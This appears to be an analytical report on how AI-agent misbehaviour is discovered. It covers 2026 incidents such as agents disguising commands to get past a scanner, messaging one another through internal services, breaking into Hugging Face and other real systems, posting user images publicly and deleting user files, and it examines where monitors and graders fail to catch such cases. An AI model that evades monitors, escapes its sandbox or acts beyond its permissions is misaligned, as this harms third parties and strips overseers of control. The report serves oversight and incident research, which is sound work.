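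In another case, the model tried to access other systems' private solutions to its problem. When a scanner blocked it, the model disguised its next attempt and stated, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it did this to get around the scanner. Checking actions one at a time is poorly suited to catching this behavior, because each step can look acceptable even when the whole sequence is something nobody would have approved.

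OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to retain instructions over long runs and added a monitor that reviews the full sequence of actions as a run proceeds. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity.

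That judgment looks generous in one case. The model issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop on that machine, and the command did no harm only because it timed out. A team that grades by outcome will rate the same behavior as minor one time and serious another, so it makes more sense to grade what the action would have done if it had succeeded.

OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. It did not publish any rates, or the dates of the first use and first failure, so outsiders cannot calculate how long the problem took to discover.

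### What OpenAI's monitor of coding agents covered

In March 2026, OpenAI said it was using GPT-5.4 Thinking, its strongest model at the time, to monitor 99.9 percent of its employees' coding agent traffic. The monitor received the full record, including tool calls and written reasoning, and the system passed serious cases to a person within 30 minutes.

OpenAI found agents that disguised commands to evade monitoring, called other copies of themselves to get around restrictions, or tried to upload files to the public internet. Some tried to plant instructions in their replies to users. One agent, after hundreds of identical requests for the time, began replying with orders to delete security files. OpenAI attributed this to extreme confusion, while some readers thought the agent was trying to make the requests stop. The company had found no sabotage, scheming or deliberate underperformance.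 It described frequencies with labels such as "rare" and "never", which are too vague to use in a latency estimate.

OpenAI acknowledged that the monitor did not cover 0.1 percent of traffic, mostly custom or local setups. It also said the monitor had flagged every case that employees had reported on their own, along with others. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because employees tend to report conspicuous cases, and a monitor can catch all of those and still miss subtle ones. Using a model to monitor copies of itself is another weakness, which OpenAI partly addressed by running several monitors, including older models, over each trajectory.

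The most serious gap was that the 99.9 percent was a share of coding traffic, which did not include the security tests that led to OpenAI's worst agent incident. OpenAI's monitors did not run on those tests.

### The incidents of 2026, date by date

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed a series of incidents in which agents did things nobody had asked for. All the incidents in the table happened in testing, training or other internal work. Each delay is the time from the start of the incident until someone first noticed it.

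| Incident | Began | Who noticed, and from what | Delay | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents leave one another messages | May 12 | An OpenAI team, late May, from an agent's activity | About 2 weeks | August |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 11 | Hugging Face, July 13–16, from security logs | 2 to 5 days | July 16 |
| Claude models break into three organizations | April (earliest) | Anthropic, July 24, from old transcripts | About 3 months | July 30 |
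| An early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into third parties' systems | January | Anthropic, August or soon after, from old transcripts | At least 6 months | September |
| OpenAI models upload files to public sites | October 2025 (earliest) | Press accounts do not say | Unknown | September 16 |
| Claude sends police a false tip | July 18 | Press accounts do not say | At most 83 days | October 9 |

The Hugging Face case began on May 12, when an agent in training that was missing a file left a note in an internal service for installing software, asking whether any other agent had it. Other agents found the note and added their own. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the service as a message board, and also saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert that staff traced to the same activity. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning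 signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop.

The agents' traffic crashed the service on July 4. The security team rebuilt it, which also wiped the messages. The leaders handling the response did not know what the messages meant, and the tests resumed. By July 8 the agents had a new board. From July 11 to 13 they broke into Hugging Face, looking for answers to their test.

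Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company's AI-assisted screening of its security logs flagged the intrusion. Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 events but did not know which model was behind them. OpenAI had the matching logs but did not know its agents were responsible, and it contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer worried about its own data. A separate alert on July 19 led OpenAI to discover its agents' activity. The next day, according to OpenAI's technical report, the companies found the same stolen credentials and outside account in both sets of records.

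Hugging Face recognized the break-in within days, but OpenAI took 68 days from the first note to the alert that led it to stop the tests. Very little of that time went to discovering the problem, because a team had seen the behavior after about two weeks. The rest passed before the problem reached people who understood it and could act. In its first announcement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, and did not mention the May observations or the June alert.

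OpenAI says that its current monitoring of written reasoning would have paged staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make the monitor better at spotting this kind of behavior, so testing it on the same incident overstates how well it works. OpenAI also limited the outside investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, to the attack itself and did not give them access to the model mainly responsible, as Fortune (2026) pointed out.

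### Anthropic's two searches

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its old test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began reviewing 141,006 runs on July 23, two days after the announcement, and had found all three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April, so evidence of it had been in Anthropic's files for about three months.

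In each case, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude's task was to break into a fictional company's computers, but it broke into real ones. One model published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed in about an hour before the package registry's automatic defenses removed it. Anthropic reached two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed anything.

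In its first search, Anthropic relied on an AI agent to choose which transcripts to examine, and the agent missed a set that also had internet access. Staff found the missing set, which contained the January incident, in August while gathering files for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, selected 9.2 million of them, about 2 percent, and Claude read those. The second search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

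Finding all four incidents is a useful but small check on the search, because a search that caught only 47 percent of such incidents would still find all four about 5 percent of the time. Staff also knew what the four looked like when they designed the search.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure, because Claude's written reasoning kept describing the real internet as simulated. By September it had concluded that the reasoning was biased toward treating the internet as simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. When researchers reran the worst case with clearer signs that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. The first cause recorded for a problem should therefore be treated as provisional, particularly when it rests on the model's own account.

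### A wiki, some uploads and a police tip

According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on the German wiki where OpenAI's agents had traded answers, and rebuilt deleted pages from its edit history. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, so even a simple alert on the number of edits would have gone off, but the wiki was dormant and probably nobody would have seen it. The researchers published on September 4. According to Fortune, OpenAI's public statement did not say when it had learned of the posts, so the delay inside the company is unknown.

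The uploads took even longer to become public. In October 2025 and again in January, OpenAI's models uploaded data and an image from their tasks to public file-hosting services without asking the user. OpenAI disclosed this on September 16, more than ten months after the first case.

The police tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5, an inexpensive released model that Anthropic had set to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Ortutay reports that on July 18 it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police system marked the message as spam and never forwarded it. People who receive a junk message have no reason to ask which model wrote it, so only Anthropic could recognize the problem.

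### How many incidents there are

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on September 26 that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents from internal testing and real-world use. The incidents included attempts to get around safeguards and avoid monitors. Most had caused no known harm.

About ten days earlier, a person briefed on OpenAI's review had put its count at roughly two dozen, according to Mills (2026), *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*. Both figures can be right, because the larger one covers more companies and includes failed attempts and some tests in which researchers deliberately tried to make models misbehave.

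A rate is more useful than either total. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5 percent of runs of a test that could be solved only by escaping. At that rate, 670,000 runs would produce about 10,000 cases. Developers carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so a large total doesn't by itself show that agents often behave this way in ordinary work.

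Incidents can also share a cause. Anthropic's four incidents all occurred in tests built by Irregular, a company that makes security tests for AI developers. Meta and Google later disclosed break-ins during Irregular's tests, and OpenAI disclosed one too. Irregular said that Meta's case involved the same problem with the test environment that Anthropic had described. Counting these as independent discoveries about four companies' models would overstate the evidence, though the open connection did not determine what each model did with it.

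### Testing and public products

These incidents may not reflect what customers will encounter. Developers had switched off some safeguards in the security tests to measure what the models could do. OpenAI later reran the kind of test that led to the Hugging Face breach and found that using ChatGPT's normal instructions and harness could cut the tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. The main model in that incident was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

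But GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were using, also took part. A hundredfold reduction may not be enough in a large product. If safeguards cut failures from 1 test run in 100 to 1 in 10,000, a service that handles a million agent runs a day would still have 100 failures daily.

The clearest example from a public product is also from July. GPT-5.6 Sol deleted users' files and entire databases without their consent, according to OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026). OpenAI had warned of such risks beforehand. Users reported these cases because they could see their files were gone. If the agent had instead copied the files to a public site, most users would not have noticed. Ordinary complaints and the transcripts people share on X are therefore likely to contain many more destructive actions than secret ones.

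Agents that a company runs internally can also harm the public directly. OpenAI found 53 cases in which agents in its training and testing systems had posted images from ChatGPT users, who had not opted out of having their data used for training, to image-hosting sites. The users had almost no chance of discovering this themselves, because they had never interacted with the agents and the links were unlisted. By September 25, OpenAI had gotten most, but not all, of the images removed.

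### How to search an agent's records

A team needs to keep the full trajectory of every run it may later want to examine: the instructions, each tool call and its result, the written reasoning, and the versions of the model and harness. Summaries written by the agent are a poor substitute because they give investigators only the agent's own account of the run. Fried and Sabin report that OpenAI found 27 summaries into which an unreleased model had inserted instructions to itself, including directions to ignore messages from the developer. The team should also store the records where the agent cannot change them.

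Graders should judge whole runs. A grader that judges each step separately misses harmful sequences of innocent-looking steps and raises far too many false alarms. If it wrongly flags 1 step in 1,000, it will flag about 86 percent of harmless 2,000-step runs at least once. A grader that judges each run once, with the same error rate, will flag 1 harmless run in 1,000. It can still miss agents that cooperate across runs, so the team should also compare runs that used the same file, account or outside site.

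At least one grader should not see the agent's reasoning. Anthropic tested new monitors that read the reasoning after the fact, and they missed the Mythos 5 case because they concluded from the reasoning that the environment was simulated. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown each tool result without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognize that a system was real. A grader that sees only actions will misjudge some harmless runs whose purpose is unclear, so it works best alongside one that also sees the reasoning.

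When anyone, including a competitor, discloses a new kind of failure, the team should search its old logs for it the same week. Anthropic's experience suggests starting with a scan of all the logs that uses little compute, then having a model do the more compute-intensive reading. The list of runs to scan should come from billing or server records, because even a perfect grader will miss an incident in a run that isn't on the list. OpenAI has been rereading its logs from earlier in the year with outside experts, Reuters reported. By October 1 it had notified more than 100 organizations, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026).

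Those organizations can supply information the developer lacks. Anthropic learned that two of its victims had noticed nothing only because it asked them, and OpenAI confirmed its part in the Hugging Face breach by comparing records. A useful notice gives the times, the addresses the requests came from, and any account names the agent used, so the recipient can search its own logs. The developer should send it before finishing the investigation, because outside organizations also delete old logs.

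Someone must also have the authority to stop a run. After the June 27 alert, responders could choose whether to stop. Under OpenAI's new rules for the most severe alerts, they should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Any employee can now report a suspected case, and can appeal to senior leaders if colleagues decide against disclosing it. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. These deadlines would have helped with the messages a team noticed in May if someone had thought them worth reporting.

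Investigators should prepare their tools in advance as well. When Hugging Face tried to analyze its attack records with leading commercial models, the providers' safety filters could not distinguish investigators from attackers and blocked the requests. The company had to switch to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and run it on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the records from leaving the company.

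## Finding problems in less-covered languages and regions

Most Western language models learn mainly from English text, and they behave somewhat differently in other languages. Most people who look for behavioral problems also work in English. A problem that only Telugu or Swahili speakers encounter can therefore last a long time before anyone who could fix it learns about it.

### How behavior changes with the language

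The broadest public comparison comes from government AI safety institutes and similar offices in Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. They tested two models with downloadable weights, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in English and nine other languages, using up to 699 prompts per language (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks. Human annotators judged whether each reply was relevant and avoided enabling harm.

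On average, one model replied acceptably 85.1 percent of the time and the other 73.7 percent. Scores in other languages tended to be slightly lower than in English, but all were within about 10 to 15 percent of the English score. The models did worst on jailbreaks, and in Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model handled only about half of them acceptably.

Models were sometimes safer in other languages than in English. On privacy, one model scored about 8 percent lower in English than in its best other language, and the other scored 14 percent lower. When the Canadian annotators tested Cantonese on a narrower set of prompts, a model was as likely to fail only in English as only in Cantonese.

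The kinds of failure also differed, with nonsense more common in Farsi, Telugu and Swahili. When asked in Telugu whether a man in Yokohama was someone's biological father, a model switched to English and described where the actress Reese Witherspoon was born. These findings come from one run per language with few annotators, so small differences between languages mean little.

Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, sent 75 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The model gave no unsafe replies in English, but 35 of its 375 replies in the other languages were unsafe, with between five and eight in each language.

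Gaikwad calculates that the chance of so large a gap arising by luck is about 1 in 770, but this treats the 375 replies as independent even though they answer the same 75 requests. Another small model graded the replies, and no Yoruba speaker checked the ones it marked unsafe in Yoruba. The result is good evidence that an English test can miss failures, but weak evidence of how often they happen.

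Gaikwad also cites a study that found up to 195 percent more safety failures in multi-turn non-English conversations than in single English messages. That comparison changes both language and length, so it can't show how much of the increase comes from language. The general pattern of weaker safety outside English has wide support, though. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, warns in its brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that safety training can weaken outside English, particularly in languages with little training text and in prompts that mix languages.

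### A phrase that irritated Chinese users

Some differences are in tone, which safety tests do not measure. In Chinese, ChatGPT kept telling people "我会稳稳地接住你", literally "I will catch you steadily", even when they asked for help with a math problem. According to WIRED's *ChatGPT Has 'Goblin' Mania in the US* (2026), people in China had mainly used the expression in psychotherapy, where it meant giving someone room to talk about their feelings. Users found it cloying and turned it into a meme.

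A developer in Chongqing built an April Fools' project around the joke, so it was common by April 1, 2026 at the latest. An OpenAI researcher put it into a sample picture for a new image model that month, so the company knew of it too. WIRED's article appeared on May 7, at least five weeks after the joke had spread in China. By then OpenAI had published a detailed investigation of the goblins, a tic in English, but no explanation of the Chinese phrase. Futurism then retold WIRED's story, so the two English accounts count as one discovery. Nobody has published the date of the first complaint, so the time to discovery is unknown.

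WIRED suggests that the phrase combines a clumsy translation of "I've got you" with the model's tendency to please. If so, an English-speaking analyst who machine-translated the Chinese replies might get "I've got you" back and see nothing wrong.

Chinese programmers had a similar complaint that autumn. Jay (2026), in *晕…这年头还有说人话的AI不* ("Are there any AIs left that talk like people?"), describes coding models whose reports in Chinese are nearly unreadable. One report contained "单腿哑火", roughly "single leg misfires". A user explained it as a literal translation of "one leg is dead", which makes sense to English-speaking programmers because they call parallel or backup routes "legs".

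### Gambling advertisements in the output

A stranger problem in Chinese also reached people who could not read the language. The technology outlet ifanr (爱范儿) traced its history in *为什么ChatGPT总爱在标题里塞色情赌博小广告？* (2026) ("Why does ChatGPT keep putting porn and gambling ads in its titles?"). In late January 2026, developers noticed fragments of Chinese gambling advertisements in Codex's messages and code. In February, they appeared in API replies.

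Foreign developers could see that something was wrong but not what it was. Ryan_Rosztoczy1 wrote in the OpenAI forum thread *Chinese gambling characters in Codex CLI message and code output?* that they had noticed the text only because OpenAI flagged one of the responses. In another thread, *Is ChatGPT hacked?*, someone translated the strings and found they were names of lotteries and betting services.

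Meanwhile, Chinese developers had stopped being surprised by the advertisements. In April, a user of the Chinese forum LINUX DO asked whether hackers had broken into the reseller that supplied their GPT access. Others congratulated the user, because they took the advertisements as proof that the model was genuine.

According to ifanr, OpenAI's support staff spent about six months asking people to combine their threads and closing new ones. They first acknowledged the problem on July 25. The advertisements reached ordinary users in mid-August, appearing in the conversation titles that ChatGPT generates. Developers had recognized the problem almost at once, so nearly all of the delay was in OpenAI's response.

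ifanr's explanation starts with the model's vocabulary, the fixed list of text fragments from which it builds its replies. OpenAI introduced a new list with GPT-4o in May 2024, and a research paper that ifanr cites found that 96 of its 100 longest Chinese entries concerned gambling, pornography or pirated video. OpenAI probably removed such spam from the text it later trained the models on, so the models hardly ever saw those entries in use and treat them as noise. When the model that writes titles fails to stop, it may pick one of them.

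This is an informed guess, since OpenAI has not explained how it generates titles. If the guess is right, the conditions for the problem existed about 20 months before anyone reported it.

### How much longer the wait is

Suppose a product handles 100 million conversations a day, a fault occurs in 1 conversation in 100,000, and 1 case in 1,000 leads to a useful report. The expected wait for a useful report, in days, is one divided by the number of useful reports a day. The table compares this wait for a fault that occurs in every language and for one that occurs at the same rate but only in a language with 0.5 percent of traffic.

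| | Every language | One language | One language, speakers report half as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations a day | 100 million | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Cases a day | 1,000 | 5 | 5 |
| Useful reports a day | 1 | 0.005 | 0.0025 |
| Expected wait | 1 day | 200 days | 400 days |
| Chance of a report within 57 days | Nearly 100% | 25% | 13% |

The last row uses 57 days because one GPT-4o update was current for that long. Most faults of this kind would not receive a useful report before such a version was replaced.

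The multiplier of 200 comes only from the language's share of traffic (1/0.005), and the multiplier of 400 also assumes half the reporting rate. A fault that is 20 times as frequent in the small language would take 10 days to find. The multipliers apply only when waiting for users to report a fault, since a tester who writes prompts in the language does not depend on its share of traffic.

### Where each channel falls short

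Ordinary users can report problems only through the routes a product offers. A thumbs-down works in any language, but a comment in Yoruba is useful only if a person or program interprets it correctly. Translating the form is not enough, because a word such as "unsafe" may have no exact equivalent, and the eBay users in Frik and colleagues' study already read that word too narrowly. People in China, where the government blocks ChatGPT, may also have no OpenAI account to complain through, and the user with the reseller probably had none.

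Business customers who work in a less-covered language may be best placed to find problems, because they can count failures on a fixed task. But there are fewer of them, so fewer kinds of task get checked. Bug bounties depend on the staff who sort reports being able to judge the model's reply. Someone who cannot read Telugu can rerun the prompt but cannot tell whether the answer is dangerous, and may close the report for lack of evidence.

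Auditors mostly test in their own language and country, as Common Sense Media did from the San Francisco Bay Area. Gaikwad argues that safety benchmarks also reflect American and British law and Western institutions, so a more thorough automated search for the harms they list will not reveal that one is missing.

Journalists need to know the language to notice a story like the one about the Chinese phrase, which WIRED ran in a newsletter devoted to China. Incident databases draw largely on English-language news, so they have the same gap in coverage. Compulsory reporting will not fill it soon. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found no jurisdiction outside the EU, California and New York that required or even encouraged AI-specific incident reports.

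The developer has the conversations in every language, but its summary figures can hide a problem in one of them. If the share of bad replies in a language with 0.5 percent of traffic jumps from 1 to 10 percent, the overall share rises only from 1 to 1.045 percent, which is too small a change to prompt an investigation.

Automatic graders are also less reliable in some languages. In the joint test, the grading model disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9 percent of replies in Japanese, 15.0 percent in Telugu and 10.6 percent in Mandarin. They disagreed most often over replies that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. The grader often passed these replies.

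The disagreement was not simply higher in languages with less text, since it was below 5 percent for Swahili. It was also below 5 percent for Cantonese, but the Cantonese annotators had no jailbreak prompts, the category that caused the most disagreement elsewhere.

A model can look safer in a language than it is if the grader misses many bad replies in that language. Suppose 20 percent of replies are bad in both English and Japanese, and the grader catches 90 percent of the bad ones in English but only half in Japanese. If it never flags a good reply, the measured rates would be 18 percent in English and 10 percent in Japanese, and the team would conclude that the model behaved better in Japanese.

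### Sampling by language

A random sample of 20,000 conversations would include about 100 in a language with 0.5 percent of traffic. A behavior would have to occur in about 1 in 33 of that language's conversations to have a 95 percent chance of appearing in the sample at least once. If the sample instead included 2,000 conversations from each language, a behavior that occurred in about 1 in 670 would have the same chance of appearing. A random sample would need about 400,000 conversations to include 2,000 in that language.

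A sample that overrepresents less-used languages does not reflect the product's overall traffic. To estimate the overall problem rate, the analyst multiplies each language's rate by its share of traffic and adds the results. Analysts should report each language's rate beside the total, because the total can hide a problem in a less-used language.

Grouping tools such as Clio also need a separate, larger sample for each less-covered language. In a sample of a million conversations, a language with 0.5 percent of traffic has 5,000. If the tool discards groups smaller than 50 to protect privacy, a behavior confined to that language must occur in at least 1 in 100 of its conversations to appear as its own group. A larger sample lowers that rate without reducing the minimum group size.

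At Clio's 2024 price, the computing for 80,000 conversations, 2,000 in each of 40 languages, would cost about $39. Having people check the graders would cost much more.

### Native speakers and local partners

A native speaker reading 200 conversations at three minutes each would need 10 hours. Covering 40 languages would take 400 hours, equivalent to 10 people working full time for a week. This review might be worth doing once per major release, with a monthly check of a few languages in rotation.

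The readers should see a random sample that includes replies the grader passed. If they find 20 bad replies and the grader flagged 10 of them, the grader catches roughly half, and the team should about double its count for that language, provided false alarms are few. This correction is crude, because with only 20 cases the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 30 to 70 percent, but it is better than assuming the grader's English catch rate.

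Native speakers also make mistakes. Annotators in the joint test sometimes changed their minds when they reread the same prompt, so two annotators should read the doubtful cases. Privacy is harder to protect in a small language because a reader may know the user or their town, so readers should come from outside the user's community where possible.

Local partners, such as a university department or a consumer group, can pass on problems that nobody would submit through an English form. The developer has to pay them, name an employee who answers their reports, and let them decide what counts as a problem.

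The joint test fell short on that last point. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), Kenya annotated and analyzed the Swahili replies but did not choose the models or define the measures, and had no documented right to repeat the test. A partner in that position can correct labels but has little opportunity to add kinds of failure the organizers had not considered.

An open invitation to look for faults is a better approach. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* mentions one such effort, a multilingual challenge focused on the Asia-Pacific region. Singapore's IMDA, a government agency, ran it with the organization Humane Intelligence in late 2024.

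### What translated tests lose

Translating an existing test set is the quickest way to test a model in a less-covered language. Gaikwad's experiment, including translation and grading, took about two hours on a laptop, and anyone can repeat it in another language. The translated prompts may not test the same thing as the originals, though.

Translation can lose the wording people use when they ask for something they shouldn't. Gaikwad lists slang, religious and political references, local euphemisms and the mixing of languages within a sentence. Machine translation can also produce the wrong language. When the Canadian team translated prompts into Cantonese, the program kept producing Mandarin, and a native speaker had to correct it heavily. English names left in a translated prompt also mix languages, which can change how the model replies.

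Laws also differ between countries. One prompt in the joint test concerned copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian annotators judged replies under Canadian law, and the copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so a reply that helped would not have been wrong.

A test can also measure a model's ability instead of its safety. Gaikwad dropped the prompts that asked for song lyrics because the model reproduced them on request in English but could not write fluent lyrics in Yoruba. Counting that failure as good behavior would have made the model look safer in Yoruba. Refusals can also be miscounted. Models refused less bluntly in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where a direct refusal would be impolite, so a program that searches for translations of "I can't help with that" will undercount refusals in those languages.

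A team can check how much translation weakened its test prompts by having native speakers rewrite 50 of them the way a local person would put them, then running both versions. If the rewritten prompts draw many more bad replies, the translated set has made the model look better behaved in that language than it is. Gaikwad expects this result, and cites work in which English-centered safety filters performed much worse once African experts had fully adapted the prompts.

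Even a perfect translation of an English test covers only the problems that English speakers thought to test for. A test for the Chinese phrase meaning "I will catch you steadily" would count how often it appears in a few thousand Chinese replies to ordinary requests, before and after each release. This test is easy to write, but someone who reads Chinese has to suggest it.

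## Judging what an absence of reports shows

When there are no reports, either the model has no problem or nobody has both recognized and reported it. The difference matters most in a safety case, a written argument that a model is safe enough for a particular use, because its writers may cite months of use of the model or its predecessor without a serious incident.

### Track records in safety cases

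In early 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. Sabotage here means harmful actions a model takes on its own initiative that could contribute to a later catastrophe. METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), but said it would have been less confident if the model had not been "publicly deployed for weeks without major incidents".

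METR needed that reassurance because it thought Opus 4.6 might have recognized that it was being tested, and because it knew the tests had missed some mild misbehavior. In its own measurements, METR had caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs and Opus 4.5 in five, though it used different methods for the two. It was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from the assessment.

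How much evidence the weeks without reports could add depends on what the public could have seen. Most of the eight routes to catastrophe that Anthropic considered involved its own research, code and computers, such as poisoning the training data of later models. Customers would see none of that, so a lack of reports from them is informative only if a model with harmful goals would also pursue those goals in customers' sessions. Anthropic concedes that its argument that the model lacks harmful goals is weaker for goals that appear only in particular situations.

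METR also could not have known that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January, because Anthropic discovered this only months later. METR's statement was still accurate because it concerned public use, but the absence of known incidents in March did not mean that none had happened.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, relies more on earlier models' records. Anthropic reasoned that people had used Opus 4.5 and its predecessors so widely, including for high-stakes work, that dangerous goals would probably have produced warning signs. Since none had appeared and Opus 4.6 was similar in training and ability, the company concluded that Opus 4.6 probably had no such goals either. Anthropic added that the argument would not work for every future model.

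In its pilot report on Claude Opus 4, by contrast, Anthropic (2025) left out most evidence from after the release because it wanted an argument it could reuse for similar later models. The main exception was a check on its methods, in which staff ran new tests on Opus 4 after its release and got results that mostly agreed with the original audit.

The pilot's approach is better for deciding on a release, because an argument that relies on weeks of public use can't be made beforehand. After release, the model's record in public is evidence worth considering, and the developer can use it to revise its estimate of the risk.

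### From silence to a probability

The size of the revision follows from a short formula:

new odds = old odds × chance of silence if the problem exists

The odds are the probability that the problem exists divided by the probability that it doesn't. The formula assumes that silence is certain when there is no problem, which is close enough to true if staff weed out false reports. When there is a problem, the chance of silence is e^(−*x*), from the formula for discovery latency, where *x* is the number of useful reports that should have arrived by now.

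Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a problem exists, which is odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. If the problem would have led to two reports by now on average, the chance of seeing none despite the problem is e^(−2), or 13.5 percent. Seeing no reports then lowers the odds to 0.111 × 0.135 = 0.015, a probability of about 1.5 percent. If the problem would have led to only 0.1 reports on average, the chance of seeing none is 90.5 percent, and the probability that the problem exists falls only to about 9 percent.

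| Reports expected by now | Chance of silence if the problem exists | Belief, starting from 10% | Belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 9% | 48% |
| 1 | 37% | 4% | 27% |
| 2 | 14% | 1.5% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.07% | 0.7% |

The initial estimate of how likely a problem is must come from other evidence, such as tests before release or the history of similar models. An assessor who distrusts those tests should start with a higher estimate, and will need a longer period without reports to reach the same conclusion.

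Waiting helps only if reports would arrive at a reasonable rate. If the expected number of reports is 0.1 every four weeks, it takes 80 weeks, or about 18 months, to reach two expected reports. That is longer than the 15 months between GPT-4o's release and its replacement.

The expected number of reports is usually uncertain, so an estimate should average the probability of receiving no reports over the possible cases. Suppose a problem, if it exists, is equally likely to be a conspicuous kind that would have produced two reports on average or an obscure kind that would have produced 0.1. The average probability of no reports is then 52 percent, and their absence lowers a 10 percent belief that the problem exists to about 5.5 percent. Using the average expected number of reports, 1.05, would give 3.7 percent, which is too low. If the problem does exist, the absence of reports raises the probability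 that it is the obscure kind from 50 to about 87 percent.

### The rule of three

A developer that grades conversations can also estimate an upper limit on how common a behavior is. A behavior that occurs at rate *p* has about a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once in 3/*p* conversations. So if a grader finds no cases in *n* randomly chosen conversations, the rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

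If a problem appears in none of 30,000 conversations, the upper limit on its rate is 1 in 10,000. A product with 100 million conversations a day could still have up to 10,000 cases daily.

The rule assumes that the grader would have caught every case. If it catches only a share *r* of them, the limit rises to 3/(*r* × *n*), so missing half the cases doubles the limit. The same correction applies to a lack of complaints. Suppose 1 case of some behavior in 1,000 leads to a complaint, and 100 million conversations have produced none. This is equivalent to finding no cases in about 100,000 perfectly graded conversations, so there could still have been up to about 3,000 cases.

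The correction is large for the monitoring described in Anthropic's February report. A Claude model acting as a supervisor read the work of employees' coding agents, and neither it nor the employees had found any action that would contribute significantly to a catastrophe. In Anthropic's tests with planted misbehavior, the supervisor caught 91 percent of 187 artificial attacks, all 37 simple attacks supplied by Britain's AISI, and all five cases staff made by editing real sessions.

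The rule of three also applies to the supervisor's misses. The supervisor caught 37 out of 37 attacks, but it could still miss up to about 8 percent of such attacks. The edited real sessions were the most realistic test but provided the weakest evidence, because they included only five attacks. The supervisor caught all five, but the rule is too rough for so small a sample, and the exact calculation allows a miss rate of up to 45 percent.

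The supervisor ran on at least 10 percent of code edits and commands for most employees. At 10 percent coverage and 91 percent detection, it would have about a 9 percent chance of catching a single bad action. If a model took such an action 30 times, the chance of at least one catch would be about 94 percent. Real coverage was somewhat better, because the supervisor also saw the earlier steps of a session. The absence of detected sabotage was therefore fairly good evidence that the model did not sabotage work repeatedly, but poor evidence that it never did so.

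A case the supervisor flagged could still be lost at a later stage. The supervisor flagged about 10,000 cases a week, a second model removed common false alarms, and a researcher read summaries of the rest and about 20 full transcripts. Anthropic had not tested the second model, though by August it had results for that stage in a newer version of the system. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) that the filtering cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases also lost most of the real alarms.

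### A trigger that has not come up yet

A model released in July can have no reported problems by December and still give bad advice on annual tax returns, because few people have asked for any. Even if the model has this flaw, the chance of seeing no reports of it by then is almost 100 percent, so their absence should barely change our estimate of whether the flaw exists. In its pilot report, Anthropic mentions a more alarming case, in which a model has dangerous goals but believes it has not yet been in a situation where acting on them would make sense.

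A lack of reports is some evidence that a model doesn't have a problem, because behaviors seldom have only one trigger. An agent that would break into another company's computers to finish an impossible task will probably also take smaller unauthorized actions when a file is missing, and millions of users create more such situations than any test set. Anthropic argues similarly that a model with slightly or partly misaligned goals would probably have done something that revealed them.

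That reply works for general dispositions but not for planted triggers. Anthropic expects narrow backdoors, which an attacker could create by tampering with training data, to be especially hard to catch. Both kinds of trigger need direct tests, but testers can list only the foreseeable ones, such as tax season, in advance.

### A behavior its victims like

People affected by a model's flattery rarely complain about it. Suppose an assessor expects two reports, assuming that 1 in 1,000 affected people will report the problem. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, the expected number is only 0.02. An absence of reports should then lower the assessor's belief that the problem exists from 10 percent to 9.8 percent, not to 1.5 percent.

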